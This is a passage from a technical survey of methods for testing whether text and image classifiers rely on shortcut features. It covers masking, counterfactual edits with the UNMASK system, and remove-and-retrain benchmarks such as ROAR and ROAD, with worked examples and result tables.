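EVAL-X instead leaves the original model alone and trains a separate evaluator. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, mask each feature with probability 0.5 during the evaluator's training, independently of the input. The evaluator q learns to predict the label y from whatever features remain by maximising

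E[log q(y | m(x, r))],

where r is the random choice of features and m(x, r) is the input with the others masked.

EVAL-X exposed a flaw in L2X, an explanation method that trains one network to select features and another to classify from the selection. On pictures of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with a single pixel per image, because the first network recognised the digit and encoded it in the choice of pixel for the second network to decode. EVAL-X had not learned this code, and its accuracy on the same selections was 11.4%, close to chance for ten digits.

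All these remedies are open to the objection that they change the model being explained. Hase and colleagues raise it against EVAL-X, whose evaluator may use different features from the model that solves the task. This is a serious defect for shortcut detection, because an evaluator trained on the labels can learn that "Spielberg" predicts a positive label even if the developer's model ignores the name. The evaluator can therefore confirm that a correlation exists in the data, but not that the developer's model relies on it. Jethani and colleagues note that the evaluator can also be trained to predict a trained model's output. This brings it closer to that model, but the two networks may still make different predictions.

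Masked fine-tuning and the training used by Hase and colleagues avoid the mismatch if the developer deploys the model that learned from masked text. They don't help with a model that is already in use. The extra training may also change the model's shortcuts. When random masking hides "wonderful" and "charm" but leaves "Spielberg", the model has to learn what it can from the name, so it could come to rely on the name more. A tester can check this by replacing the name with an unknown director's, which keeps the sentence natural, and comparing Δp before and after the extra training.

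### Masking parts of an image

The same test works on images, with flagged regions in place of tokens, and it has the same weaknesses. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, extend the OSCAR method, which compares attribution maps from three models. They map the shortcut and the genuine evidence in each image, then group images with similar maps. To test the maps, they divide each image into 256 cells and mask either the 32 top shortcut cells, the 32 top cells for genuine evidence, or 32 random cells. They measure accuracy and the gap between the best and worst groups, which should shrink if masking removes a shortcut.

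In a ResNet that separates landbirds from waterbirds, masking the shortcut cells of each image's group raised accuracy by 1.3 points, while masking genuine evidence lowered it by 26.5 points and random masking lowered it by 8.7. But even masking the shortcut cells slightly widened the gap between groups. The shortcut was the background, and masking an eighth of the image leaves much of it visible. In a vision transformer that looks for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut, masking shortcut cells raised accuracy by 1.1 points and narrowed the gap by 7.3 points.

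Achara and colleagues do not treat these tests as conclusive, because masked images may be unfamiliar to the model. With a finer grid, random masking sometimes did more damage than masking the chosen cells. Masking also did poorly on tissue slides where the shortcut was the medical centre. For a ResNet, it lowered accuracy by 4.1 points and widened the gap by 9.7. The centre can show in the staining and texture of the whole slide, so the unmasked grid cells may still reveal it.

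## Rewriting inputs to remove one feature and keep the label

A *counterfactual edit* is a rewritten input that lacks the flagged feature but keeps its correct label and still reads naturally. Deleting "Spielberg" would break the grammar, but replacing it with an invented name, as in "Harmon tells this old story with wonderful energy and charm", doesn't, so broken grammar can't explain a fall in the probability of "positive". These edits test for what *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) calls *counterfactual invariance*, which means that the model's predictions don't change when parts of the input that shouldn't matter are changed.

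In human ratings, rewriting did less damage than deletion. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, showed crowd workers original texts beside altered ones. When a language model had removed or weakened one word, the workers judged 95.5% of the altered texts fluent and thought 89.8% had kept their label. With plain deletion, they judged 43.5% fluent and thought 73.7% had kept their label.

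### What an edit must satisfy

An edit has to meet three requirements:

- *The feature is gone.* If the feature is a rule about the text, such as "the hypothesis contains 'never'", a program can check this.
- *The correct label is the same.* If the edit changes the right answer, even a perfect model will change its output.
- *Little else has moved.* Otherwise the shift may come from some other difference between the two texts.

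The third requirement is the hardest to meet, because language models now write most of these edits and tend to tidy up the rest of the text too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) noticed in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever change they had asked for. Suppose a classifier gives reviews higher scores for mentioning "Spielberg" and lower scores for typos. If an edit replaces "Spielberg" with "Harmon" and also fixes three typos, the first change lowers the score and the second raises it, which can hide the classifier's reliance on the name.

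Their remedy is to edit twice. Let x′ be the rewrite without the feature, and let x″ be a second rewrite that puts the feature back into x′. Both texts now have clean spelling, so the tester compares them with each other instead of with the original:

Δp = p(positive | x′) − p(positive | x″).

The side effects cancel on average if they are equally common in both directions and add the same amount to the output whether or not the feature is present. The second condition may fail for a confident classifier, since a probability near 1 can't rise much.

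Reber and colleagues tried this on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify sentiment. They measured the effect of a film review's length, which should be close to zero, and resampled the reviews to make length increasingly correlated with positive sentiment. As the correlation grew, a simple comparison of long and short reviews showed a larger effect of length. The estimate from single rewrites was near zero but drifted downwards, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

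Some features can't be removed without changing either the label or something else in the input. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a premise that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time" and a hypothesis that it "will not grow". To remove "not" and keep the label, an editor has to change other words too, for instance by writing "will shrink" or "will stay the same", and a model may respond differently to each. The measured shift then depends on the new wording as well as on "not". A tester can write several versions and report how much their results differ.

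### How UNMASK selects features to test

UNMASK, the system that tested BERT and RoBERTa for correlated patterns in MNLI, automates the whole process. GPT-4o used batches of 40 training examples to propose 625 patterns, each written as a line of code. One returns true if the premise contains "always", "all" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never", "none" or "no". Ravuru and Srivastava removed duplicates and faulty code, which left 172 patterns.

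They then tested each pattern against each label, using 5,000 training examples split into 70% for discovery and 30% for replication. The test starts from four counts:

| | Has the label | Has another label |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern present | a | b |
| Pattern absent | c | d |

odds ratio = ad / bc.

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of counts at least as uneven as those observed if the pattern and the label were unrelated, and it remains valid when the counts are small.

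With 172 patterns and three labels there are 516 tests, so up to about 26 would pass at the 0.05 level by chance alone. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × 0.05.

The first k results pass, and here the largest passing p-value was about 0.004. A pattern also needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and had to be significant again in the replication data. Ravuru and Srivastava ranked the remaining patterns by a combination of odds ratio, coverage (the share of the label's examples with the pattern) and precision (the share of the pattern's examples with the label), and kept ten.

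The pattern of "always" with "never" came first, but its odds ratio of 10.01 is based on very few examples. The replication data held 1,500 examples, about 500 of them contradictions. A coverage of 1.0% means about five contradictions had the pattern, and a precision of 0.83 means one example with a different label did. With counts of five and one, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.2 to 86. The paper describes its p-value of 0.018 as corrected for multiple testing, but an uncorrected Fisher test on these counts gives the same value.

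The next step is a cheap check of the model on examples where the cue and the label conflict. If "never" goes with contradiction, the useful examples contain "never" but are not contradictions. A model that relies on the word will still predict "contradiction" too often there. The check compares

r(present) = P(model predicts the associated label | pattern present, correct label different)

with the rate at which the model predicts that label when the pattern is absent, using a one-sided test at the 0.01 level. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, including those that later failed the causal test, so in this study the check eliminated nothing. A high rate can also have other causes. For example, neutral pairs that contain a negation may simply be harder to tell from contradictions.

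### The paired shift and its results

GPT-4o then edited texts that had each pattern to remove it. A program checked that the pattern was gone, and a model from another family, Qwen3-32B, labelled the edited text without seeing the original label. If either check failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. For each accepted pair, Δp is the change in the probability of the label associated with the pattern, again edited minus original. The formula printed in the paper uses the edited text in both terms. This is evidently a mistake, because it would make every shift zero.

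A paired t-test checks whether the mean shift differs from zero:

t = mean(Δp) / (s/√n),

where s is the standard deviation of the shifts and n is the number of pairs. Each text serves as its own control, so differences in difficulty between texts don't add noise. A pattern counts as exploited under three conditions: the mean shift is below −0.03, it is significant at the 0.01 level, and removing the pattern lowers the probability rather than raising it. The third condition is redundant, since a mean below −0.03 is already negative.

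Nine patterns met the conditions for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and each pattern's result was the same in all three training runs. The table shows six of the ten patterns.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Mean shift (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
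| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "There" or a form of "to be" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

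The mean shifts are evidently BERT's, because the paper puts RoBERTa's shifts below 3 points for the patterns that only BERT used.

A high odds ratio doesn't guarantee reliance, but the last row, which Ravuru and Srivastava present as proof of this, is weak evidence for it. Its mean shift of −7.4 points is larger than the −6.8 that counted as exploitation in the row above, but 27 pairs were too few to make it significant. The paper estimates the test's power, the chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, at 0.34, which corresponds to a significance level of 0.05. At the 0.01 level the study used, the power is only about 0.15, so it is still undecided whether BERT relies on this pattern.

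The patterns that only BERT used are better evidence. For "there" with "no", the same 78 edits clearly affected BERT (p = 0.0025) but not RoBERTa (p = 0.91).

### Whether the label survived

One graduate-level reviewer checked 100 edits that the system had accepted. The edit preserved the label in 94 of them (45 of 50 for MNLI, and 49 of 50 for CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not). The five MNLI failures were borderline cases in which the edit softened a claim, for instance by changing "never" to "rarely", and all five would pass under a more lenient reading.

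Even a few such failures matter when the shifts are small. If 10% of the edits turn a contradiction into a neutral pair, and a model without any shortcut correctly lowers its probability of "contradiction" from 0.90 to 0.10 on those pairs, the mean shift is −0.08. That is about the size of the shifts in the table for patterns associated with contradiction. The audited errors were subtler than this, so their real effect is probably smaller. RoBERTa gives some evidence that changed labels did not cause BERT's shift for "there" with "no", because RoBERTa is more accurate on MNLI and should then have shifted too. This comparison can't rule out changed labels for the six patterns that moved both models. A tester could have people check every pair, then recompute the mean without the failures.

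An automatic judge can't replace this check. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had five language models write edits meant to change the label, then compared the verdicts of 15 judge models with those of 90 people. The judges that agreed best with people were unrelated to the model that wrote the edits and had no extra training on the dataset. Judges with that training did worse, although they were usually the most accurate on the dataset's ordinary texts. Even the best judge's estimate of how many labels had changed differed from the human estimate by 22.78% on average. Qwen3-32B was a sensible choice by these standards. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80.3% of 1,350 deliberately contentious inference examples.

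### Several features removed at once

When a text has several of the ten patterns, UNMASK removes them together. In one published edit, the original hypothesis reads that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may be pagodas because "no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, they "cannot" be pagodas because the style "is unknown". The edit also deletes "all" from the premise twice. Together, these changes remove four patterns.

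When an edit removes several patterns at once, their joint effect counts in full towards each pattern. If removing "Spielberg" lowers a probability by 0.05 and removing "Oscar" lowers it by another 0.10, removing both gives each name a score of 0.15. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore call the shift an upper bound on each pattern's own contribution. This holds if the removed patterns all push the output the same way. If one pushes towards another label, the joint shift can be smaller than the shift from removing a single pattern. Joint edits do have an advantage when two cues carry the same information.

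On CivilComments, all ten patterns counted as exploited under joint edits, with shifts of roughly 24 to 67 points. Ravuru and Srivastava then ran a stricter test there that removes one pattern and keeps the others. For BERT, nine patterns passed, but interjections failed (p = 0.068) despite a shift of −24.3 points under joint edits. Testers who want to name a single shortcut should use the stricter test. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) cautions that isolating the effect of one property of a text requires a good description of everything else in it, because leaving out something relevant biases the estimate.

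The largest shift on CivilComments, 66.8 points for BERT, came from derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". These words are relevant to the task, since insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, but the shift shows that BERT often misses toxicity expressed in other words.

### Features that do not fit a rule

The edit about temples also shows a weakness in the first requirement. The program counts negation as gone whenever its rule returns false, and the rule lists "can't" and twenty other words but not "cannot". A model that responds to negation in general would react little to this edit, so the tester would underestimate how much it relies on negation.

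UNMASK also misses topic and style, which no rule captures. A language model can edit a text to change a broad concept like these, but it is harder to check that the result is the right counterfactual. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built artificial datasets where the right counterfactual is known. For job applications, they specified how concepts such as gender, education and experience influence one another, drew a value for each, and had GPT-4o write matching personal statements. To make a counterfactual, they changed one concept, updated the concepts that depend on it, and had GPT-4o write the statement again with the same template and background details.

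They then checked how often each explanation method correctly picked which of two changes affected a model's output more. Edits by a language model scored 0.49, about the same as guessing (0.5). The best method, which looks for a similar existing text that already has the changed concept, scored 0.74. An earlier benchmark, which used reference edits written by people, gave the opposite ranking. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models imitate human editing well, but that a human edit may not match what the process that generated the data would have produced.

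The reference also includes knock-on changes, such as the effect of gender on education. A tester who replaces a director's name wants no such changes, so the low score is little evidence against simple substitutions. It matters more for edits to concepts such as gender or social class, where the tester has to decide which other properties should change too.

### What the sentiment result means

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran their system on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. It selected ten patterns for each, all lists of sentiment words or similar phrases, with average odds ratios of about 5. Five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB had enough examples for the causal test, and none counted as exploited. The mean shifts were only −0.26 and −0.67 points. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this a success because sentiment words are what the task is about, and they write in an appendix that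 the model has "learned to ignore" them.

If an edit removes "superb" from a positive review and keeps the review positive, it has to express the praise in some other way. The printed instructions forbid simply swapping in a synonym, but any valid edit must still supply equivalent evidence. An unchanged output therefore shows only that the model doesn't depend on that wording. The model may still depend heavily on sentiment words in general.

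A second edit with the opposite meaning separates the possibilities. For the invented sentence "The acting was superb", the probability of "positive" should respond as follows:

| Model | "superb" becomes "excellent" | "superb" becomes "dreadful" |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to sentiment words in general | No change | Falls |
| Recognises praise only by the word "superb" | Falls | Falls |
| Ignores this word | No change | No change |

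The sentiment experiment used only the first kind of edit, which can't distinguish a model that uses sentiment words properly from one that ignores them. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, made the second kind automatically by replacing sentiment words with antonyms and reversing the label. They used the new texts for training, but the same edits would also work as a test. The outcome isn't certain, since ordinary classifiers in their study lost 10–37% in accuracy on label-reversing edits written by people.

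Other evidence suggests that such models respond to individual words. When Chen and Besenk deleted the most influential word from SST-2 sentences without replacing it, 17.57% of DistilBERT's predictions changed class. The null result on sentiment also comes from a single training run of BERT. It supports the narrow claim that this model didn't depend on the listed words when other words indicated the same sentiment.

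### Using the confirmed features to retrain

If the flagged patterns are real shortcuts, training a model to rely on them less should improve its accuracy on examples where they mislead. Ravuru and Srivastava tried several ways to do this, and two are most relevant here. *Deep feature reweighting* retrains only the model's last layer, on data with equal numbers of examples for each combination of label and pattern. *Product of experts* trains a simple model on the patterns alone and combines it with the main model during training, so that the main model gains less from using the patterns. A weighted version of product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%.

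On CivilComments, whether patterns from UNMASK did better than single-word statistics depended on the retraining method. With deep feature reweighting, BERT's worst-group accuracy was 71.84% using UNMASK's patterns and 68.19% using the best alternative, single-word statistics filtered by the same validation tests. An earlier study with hand-labelled groups reached 70.1%. With product of experts, UNMASK's patterns gave 65.96% and plain single-word statistics gave 69.34%.

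The accuracies for individual groups explain the reversal. Under product of experts, the patterns from UNMASK made BERT more accurate than the rival sources did on non-toxic comments about all eight demographic identities, but less accurate on toxic comments about all eight. Averaged over the 16 groups, the methods' accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other. The worst group happened to be a toxic one, so the trade-off lowered worst-group accuracy. A gain after retraining therefore depends on both the detector and the retraining method, and a tester who tries only one retraining method may rank the detectors wrongly.

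The causal test added little to these results. BERT scored 71.84% with only the nine patterns that passed the stricter test and 70.67% with all ten, a difference smaller than the standard deviations between training runs (1.9 and 2.8 points).

A smaller shift after retraining also doesn't prove that the model is better. On MNLI, deep feature reweighting reduced BERT's average Δp by 62%, but its worst-group accuracy fell from 62.07% to 37.93%. One possible reason is that a model with less confident outputs shifts less under any edit. Testers should report accuracy alongside Δp.

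### Letting an attribution method choose the word

Unlike UNMASK, which starts from patterns across a dataset, Chen and Besenk start from individual predictions and use an attribution method to choose which word to edit. Their approach is a form of *metamorphic testing*, a software-engineering technique for programs whose correct output is unknown. The tester checks whether two outputs are related as expected. Here, the predicted class should stay the same if an edit preserves the text's meaning.

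They tested four classifiers on film reviews, news topics and reports from the software site GitHub. For each correctly classified text, an attribution method picked the most influential word, and a language model then removed or weakened it, for example by changing "superb" to "good". In a second kind of edit, the language model inserted a misleading word taken from texts that the classifier had got wrong. Each edited text x′ then had to pass two automatic checks against the original x:

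min{P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x)} > 0.08,

log [perplexity(x′) / perplexity(x)] ≤ 0.3.

The first check is that the original and edited texts each follow from the other, so that the edit has neither added nor lost important content. The second checks fluency by letting perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, rise by no more than about 35%. People judged that 94.7% of the edits that passed the entailment threshold had kept their label, even though the threshold, 0.08, looks very lenient.

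The SST-2 deletions changed 17.57% of DistilBERT's predictions, but only 1.71% of all edits both changed the prediction and passed these checks. In most cases where the prediction changed, the deletion had damaged the text's meaning or fluency.

The abstract reports 2.30 times as many verified failures as simpler strategies. That figure combines the effect of the attribution method with the effect of using a language model to write the edits, which the simpler strategies lacked. A fairer test of the attribution method keeps the language model and varies only how the word is chosen. When the word to remove or weaken was chosen by occlusion, which masks one word at a time, 4.63% of edits produced a verified change of class, compared with 3.91% when it was chosen at random. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to about seven extra failures per 1,000 edits. For inserted words,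 occlusion made no reliable difference. Like the spurious score, these counts miss any shift in probability that doesn't change the predicted class.

As with deletion, a changed prediction doesn't show that the word was spurious. "Good" is weaker praise than "superb", so some fall in the probability of "positive" is correct. People write "bug" in GitHub reports because they are reporting one, yet Chen and Besenk count it as a shortcut when a classifier changes its answer after the word is removed. Their news example is more convincing, because removing "(AFP)", a news agency's tag, from a headline about European stocks changed the predicted topic, although the tag doesn't indicate the topic. A developer could test whether this is a general shortcut by removing the tag from many headlines, which read naturally without it, and measuring the mean Δp.

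## Retraining without the flagged features

In a *retraining test*, a tester removes the flagged features from both the training and test data, trains a new model and measures its accuracy. This addresses the main objection to deletion, because the new model has trained on altered inputs and any drop in its accuracy should come only from missing information. But most problems with these tests arise because the tester ran the detector on a different model.

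### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the best-known version, *remove and retrain* (ROAR), for image classifiers:

1. Train a model on the original images, and use an attribution method to score every pixel in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the top-scoring 10% of pixels with a fixed average colour. Make further copies of the data with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
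3. Train a new model of the same design from scratch on each altered training set, and measure its accuracy on the matching test set.
4. Repeat step 3 with five random starting points and average the results.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen pixels. A good attribution method should lower accuracy more than random removal does.

A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, reached 76.7% accuracy. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut the same network's accuracy to 0.5%, but a network trained on images altered this way reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the altered images, which is the reason for retraining.

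The next table gives the accuracy on ImageNet after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed. Lower is better for the attribution method.

| Choice of pixels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge filter | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% |

Three popular methods did worse than random removal, and worse than an edge filter that ignores the model. Hooker and colleagues found similar results on photographs of birds and food. Guided backpropagation slightly beat random removal when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than random removal. Squared SmoothGrad squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance instead.

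### Information in the data and use by the model

Suppose every review in a dataset ends with a line that gives the director's name and the director's ID number in a film database. Either one identifies the director, so they are exact copies as far as information goes. The director predicts the label 90% of the time, positive and negative labels are equally common, and nothing else in the text helps. The original model uses only the name. A tester removes whatever a detector flags, first from the original model's inputs and then from all the data before training a new model:

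| Flagged | Correct? | Original model's accuracy | New model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | 50% | 90% |
| ID number | No | 90% | 90% |
| Both | Only the name | 50% | 50% |

Flagging the name is correct, but accuracy doesn't drop after retraining without it because the new model uses the ID number instead. A detector that wrongly flags only the ID number gets the same score. A detector that flags both gets the best score because accuracy drops to chance, even though one of its flags is false.

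If training goes well, accuracy after retraining approaches

max over g of P(g(x without R) = y),

where R holds the flagged features and g can be any model of the chosen design. The original model doesn't appear in this expression, and affects the result only through the detector's choice of R. The test measures how much information about the label is left in the data, whereas a shortcut is a feature that one particular model uses.

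Hooker and colleagues knew that copies of a feature could make a correct flag look wrong. They expected accuracy to fall sharply once the last copy was removed, so a tester who tried several removal levels would notice. In the example, however, if a detector ranks the name first and the ID number last, accuracy would fall only at the very end, and a poor ranking can produce the same curve. Images also often contain copies, and a model retrained on a random tenth of the pixels still reached 63.5% accuracy on ImageNet.

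ROAR can also give the wrong result when a shortcut is rare. In the earlier example, relying on "Spielberg" slightly lowered the classifier's accuracy. A new model trained without the name might classify the affected reviews correctly, so accuracy would rise and the correct flag would be scored as a failure. Wang and colleagues also masked words and retrained a text classifier, but to make it more robust.

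### When the removed positions reveal the label

Removing features can also add information. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution method highlights the object, so the tester blanks out the left side of some images and the right side of others. A model retrained on these images can then predict the label from the position of the blank area. This is an example of *mask leakage*, in which the pattern of removed positions reveals the label.

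To measure it, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values, for CIFAR-10. Masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients gave almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. They separate the leak from the rest with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For class C, mask M and altered image x′,

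I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side is what a new model can learn about the class. The first term on the right, which the test should measure, is the class information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The second is the class information in the mask. The third can cancel the second, but it is zero if the mask can be determined from the altered image, for example when every removed pixel has the same colour.

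Leakage occurs in text too. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) discusses the word "and", which is slightly more common in positive film reviews. Suppose it occurs in 60 of 100 positive reviews and 40 of 100 negative ones, so a classifier that uses only this word gets 60% right. If an attribution method flags "and" only in the positive reviews, the tester deletes it there, and it remains only in the 40 negative ones. A new model can label those 40 reviews negative and everything else positive, which gets 140 of 200 right. Accuracy then rises to 70%, even though the tester removed a word that predicts the label.

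Rong and colleagues make the mask harder to detect by replacing each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The weights are 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are missing too, they solve the equations for all the removed pixels together.

When testers filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour, their ranking of eight attribution methods depended on whether they removed the most or the least important pixels first. The rank correlation between the two resulting rankings was −0.01. Smoothed integrated gradients came last of four related methods in one order and first in the other. Leakage would explain this because it raises accuracy in both orders, and higher accuracy counts against a method when the most important pixels are removed first but in its favour when the least important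 are. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61.

The filling also made retraining nearly unnecessary, since rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 in the two removal orders. Rong and colleagues therefore drop retraining and call the result *remove and debias* (ROAD). Evaluating integrated gradients took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR. For shortcut detection, the greater advantage is that ROAD tests the original model. It can still fail if a detector flags only part of a watermark, because filling the gap from the surrounding pixels may restore the missing part.

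*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids leakage more directly by using masks that depend on neither the image nor the label, so I(C; M) is exactly zero.

### Blurred maps and shifted inputs

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) shows that blurring alone can improve an attribution map's ROAR score. By the *data processing inequality*, processing a signal without access to its source can't increase the information it carries about that source. Blurring doesn't use the model, so it can't add information about the model to the map.

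They prove that a score can improve even when all information about the model is lost. For example, suppose the inputs are two coin flips and the label equals the first. Half of all models use the first coin and half use the second, and an attribution method correctly reports which. Removing the reported coin and retraining gives 50% accuracy when the first coin is removed and 100% when the second is, an average of 75%. A rule that always names the first coin gives 50% every time. Lower is better in ROAR, so this rule scores better even though it ignores the model. It names the feature that is informative in the data, whether or not the model uses it, which is the same problem as in the example with the director's name.

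Song and colleagues then tested two filters on nine kinds of map, three image datasets and three removal levels, which gave 81 comparisons per filter. Blurring lowered the retrained model's accuracy in 76 comparisons, and a filter that spreads the highest values lowered it in 74. Under ROAD, the counts were 78 and 76. All these counts are based only on the direction of each change, and some changes were small.

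The shape of the removed area seems to be the cause. On bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71% after half the pixels were removed at random, but 28% after a random rectangle of the same size was removed. Blurring a map makes its mask more like the rectangle. This also casts doubt on the success of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry each map is alongside its score. A tester could also use the same mask, moved to a random position, as the control, so that the shape stays the same.

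Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to removing whole pixels at all. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in one feature and by 2 in another. One attribution method gives these features weights of 1 and 2, and another gives them 2 and 1. Accuracy falls only after both features are gone, so ROAR can't tell the better method from the worse. GOAR instead shifts every input by a small amount in the direction opposite to its attribution scores:

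1. Subtract a multiple of the attribution scores from the input.
2. Add a little noise and clean the result with a diffusion model, so that the subtraction leaves no pattern for the new model to learn.
3. Retrain on the shifted data at several strengths, and count every example that the new models have misclassified at least once. The count is cumulative because a large shift can make the classes easy to separate again.

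Park and colleagues compared GOAR with ROAR on three tabular datasets where an interpretable model, such as logistic regression, supplied the correct features. The correlation between a method's score and its overlap with these features was 0.97, 0.95 and 0.66 for GOAR, but −0.75, −0.63 and −0.87 for ROAR, so ROAR tended to favour the less accurate methods. However, GOAR needs a diffusion model for the data. It also still involves retraining, so if it shifted only the director's name, the new model could still use the ID number.

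### Masking text in rounds

Madsen and colleagues address the problem of copies with *recursive ROAR*, which masks the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, retrains the model, scores the remaining tokens again with the new model, and masks the next 10%. If the new model relies on another cue, a good method will flag that cue in the next round.

They summarise the result with the *relative area between curves*,

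RACU = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the performance with everything masked).

Suppose a tester masks 0%, 50% and 100% of the tokens. Performance falls from 0.90 to 0.80 to 0.50 with random choices, and from 0.90 to 0.60 to 0.50 with the method's choices. The area between the two curves is 0.10, and the area between the random curve and the 0.50 level is 0.25, so RACU is 40%. A negative value means the method did worse than random.

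The table gives some of their results. The bAbI task consists of artificial stories with questions that require three facts.

| Dataset | Method | LSTM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Gradient | 3.1% | 25.4% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Integrated gradients | 32.5% | 35.1% |
| Inference (SNLI) | Gradient | 18.7% | 50.7% |
| Inference (SNLI) | Integrated gradients | −13.9% | 56.7% |
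| bAbI, three facts | Gradient | 73.0% | 34.0% |
| bAbI, three facts | Integrated gradients | 25.9% | −27.9% |

No method was best throughout. On SNLI, integrated gradients did worse than random with one model and better than the gradient with another. Scoring the tokens again, as the recursive version does, made a large difference on long medical records, where the gradient beat random masking only in that version.

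In the example with the director's name, a correct detector scores well under recursive ROAR. It flags the name in the first round and the ID number in the second, and accuracy falls to 50%. But a detector that wrongly flagged the ID number first and then correctly flagged the name would produce the same accuracy curve. The detector also explains a new model in each round. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test evaluates a model design rather than a specific trained model.

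Madsen and colleagues later removed this limitation with masked fine-tuning, which lets them repeat the scoring and masking on one model without retraining it.

### Features that count against the label

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, investigate why respectable attribution methods do worse than random removal. They blame the difference between what a model has learned and what the data contain, and trace much of it to negative scores. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first. Features that count strongly against the label have the lowest scores, so they stay in the data despite being highly relevant.

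Handwritten digits show how this distorts the test. Suppose 1s and 7s share a vertical stroke. The stroke counts towards the label in a picture of a 1, so the tester removes it. It counts against the label in a picture of a 7, because it also suggests a 1, so the tester leaves it in. Only the 7s in the altered data have the stroke, so a new model can learn that it means "7". The word "and" leaked the label in the same way.

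A feature can get a negative score even when it is evidence for the label. Classifiers usually compute a raw score for each class and turn these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the raw scores are 2 for "7" and 0 for "1", the probability of "7" is 88%. A stroke that is evidence for both digits, adding 0.5 to the raw score for "7" and 2 to the raw score for "1", lowers the probability of "7" to 62%.

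The simplest remedy is to remove features by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. Hooker and colleagues had already done the equivalent by squaring the scores. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation then went from worse than random removal to slightly better. Removal by size doesn't help with copies, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, because a copy that the original model doesn't use has a score near zero and stays in the data.

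### Keeping the flagged features instead

Cai and colleagues prefer the reverse test, *keep and retrain*, which keeps only the top-scoring features and removes the rest, so higher accuracy is better. Hooker and colleagues had found that this test barely separated the methods, while ROAR separated them well. Cai and colleagues reply that the comparison was unfair, because ROAR's separation came partly from mixing signed scores with squared ones.

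*Keep and fine-tune* takes less compute because it continues training the original model on altered images instead of starting from scratch. The most restricted version freezes all the hidden layers and trains only the classification head, the final layer that turns the network's internal features into class scores. A companion test removes features according to the size of their scores and also trains only the head.

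The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with 90% of the pixels removed.

| Test | Better | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove and retrain | Lower | 63.3% | 74.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| Keep and retrain | Higher | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| Keep, fine-tune all layers | Higher | 42.2% | 46.4% | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| Keep, fine-tune head only | Higher | 19.1% | 19.8% | 23.9% | 31.6% |
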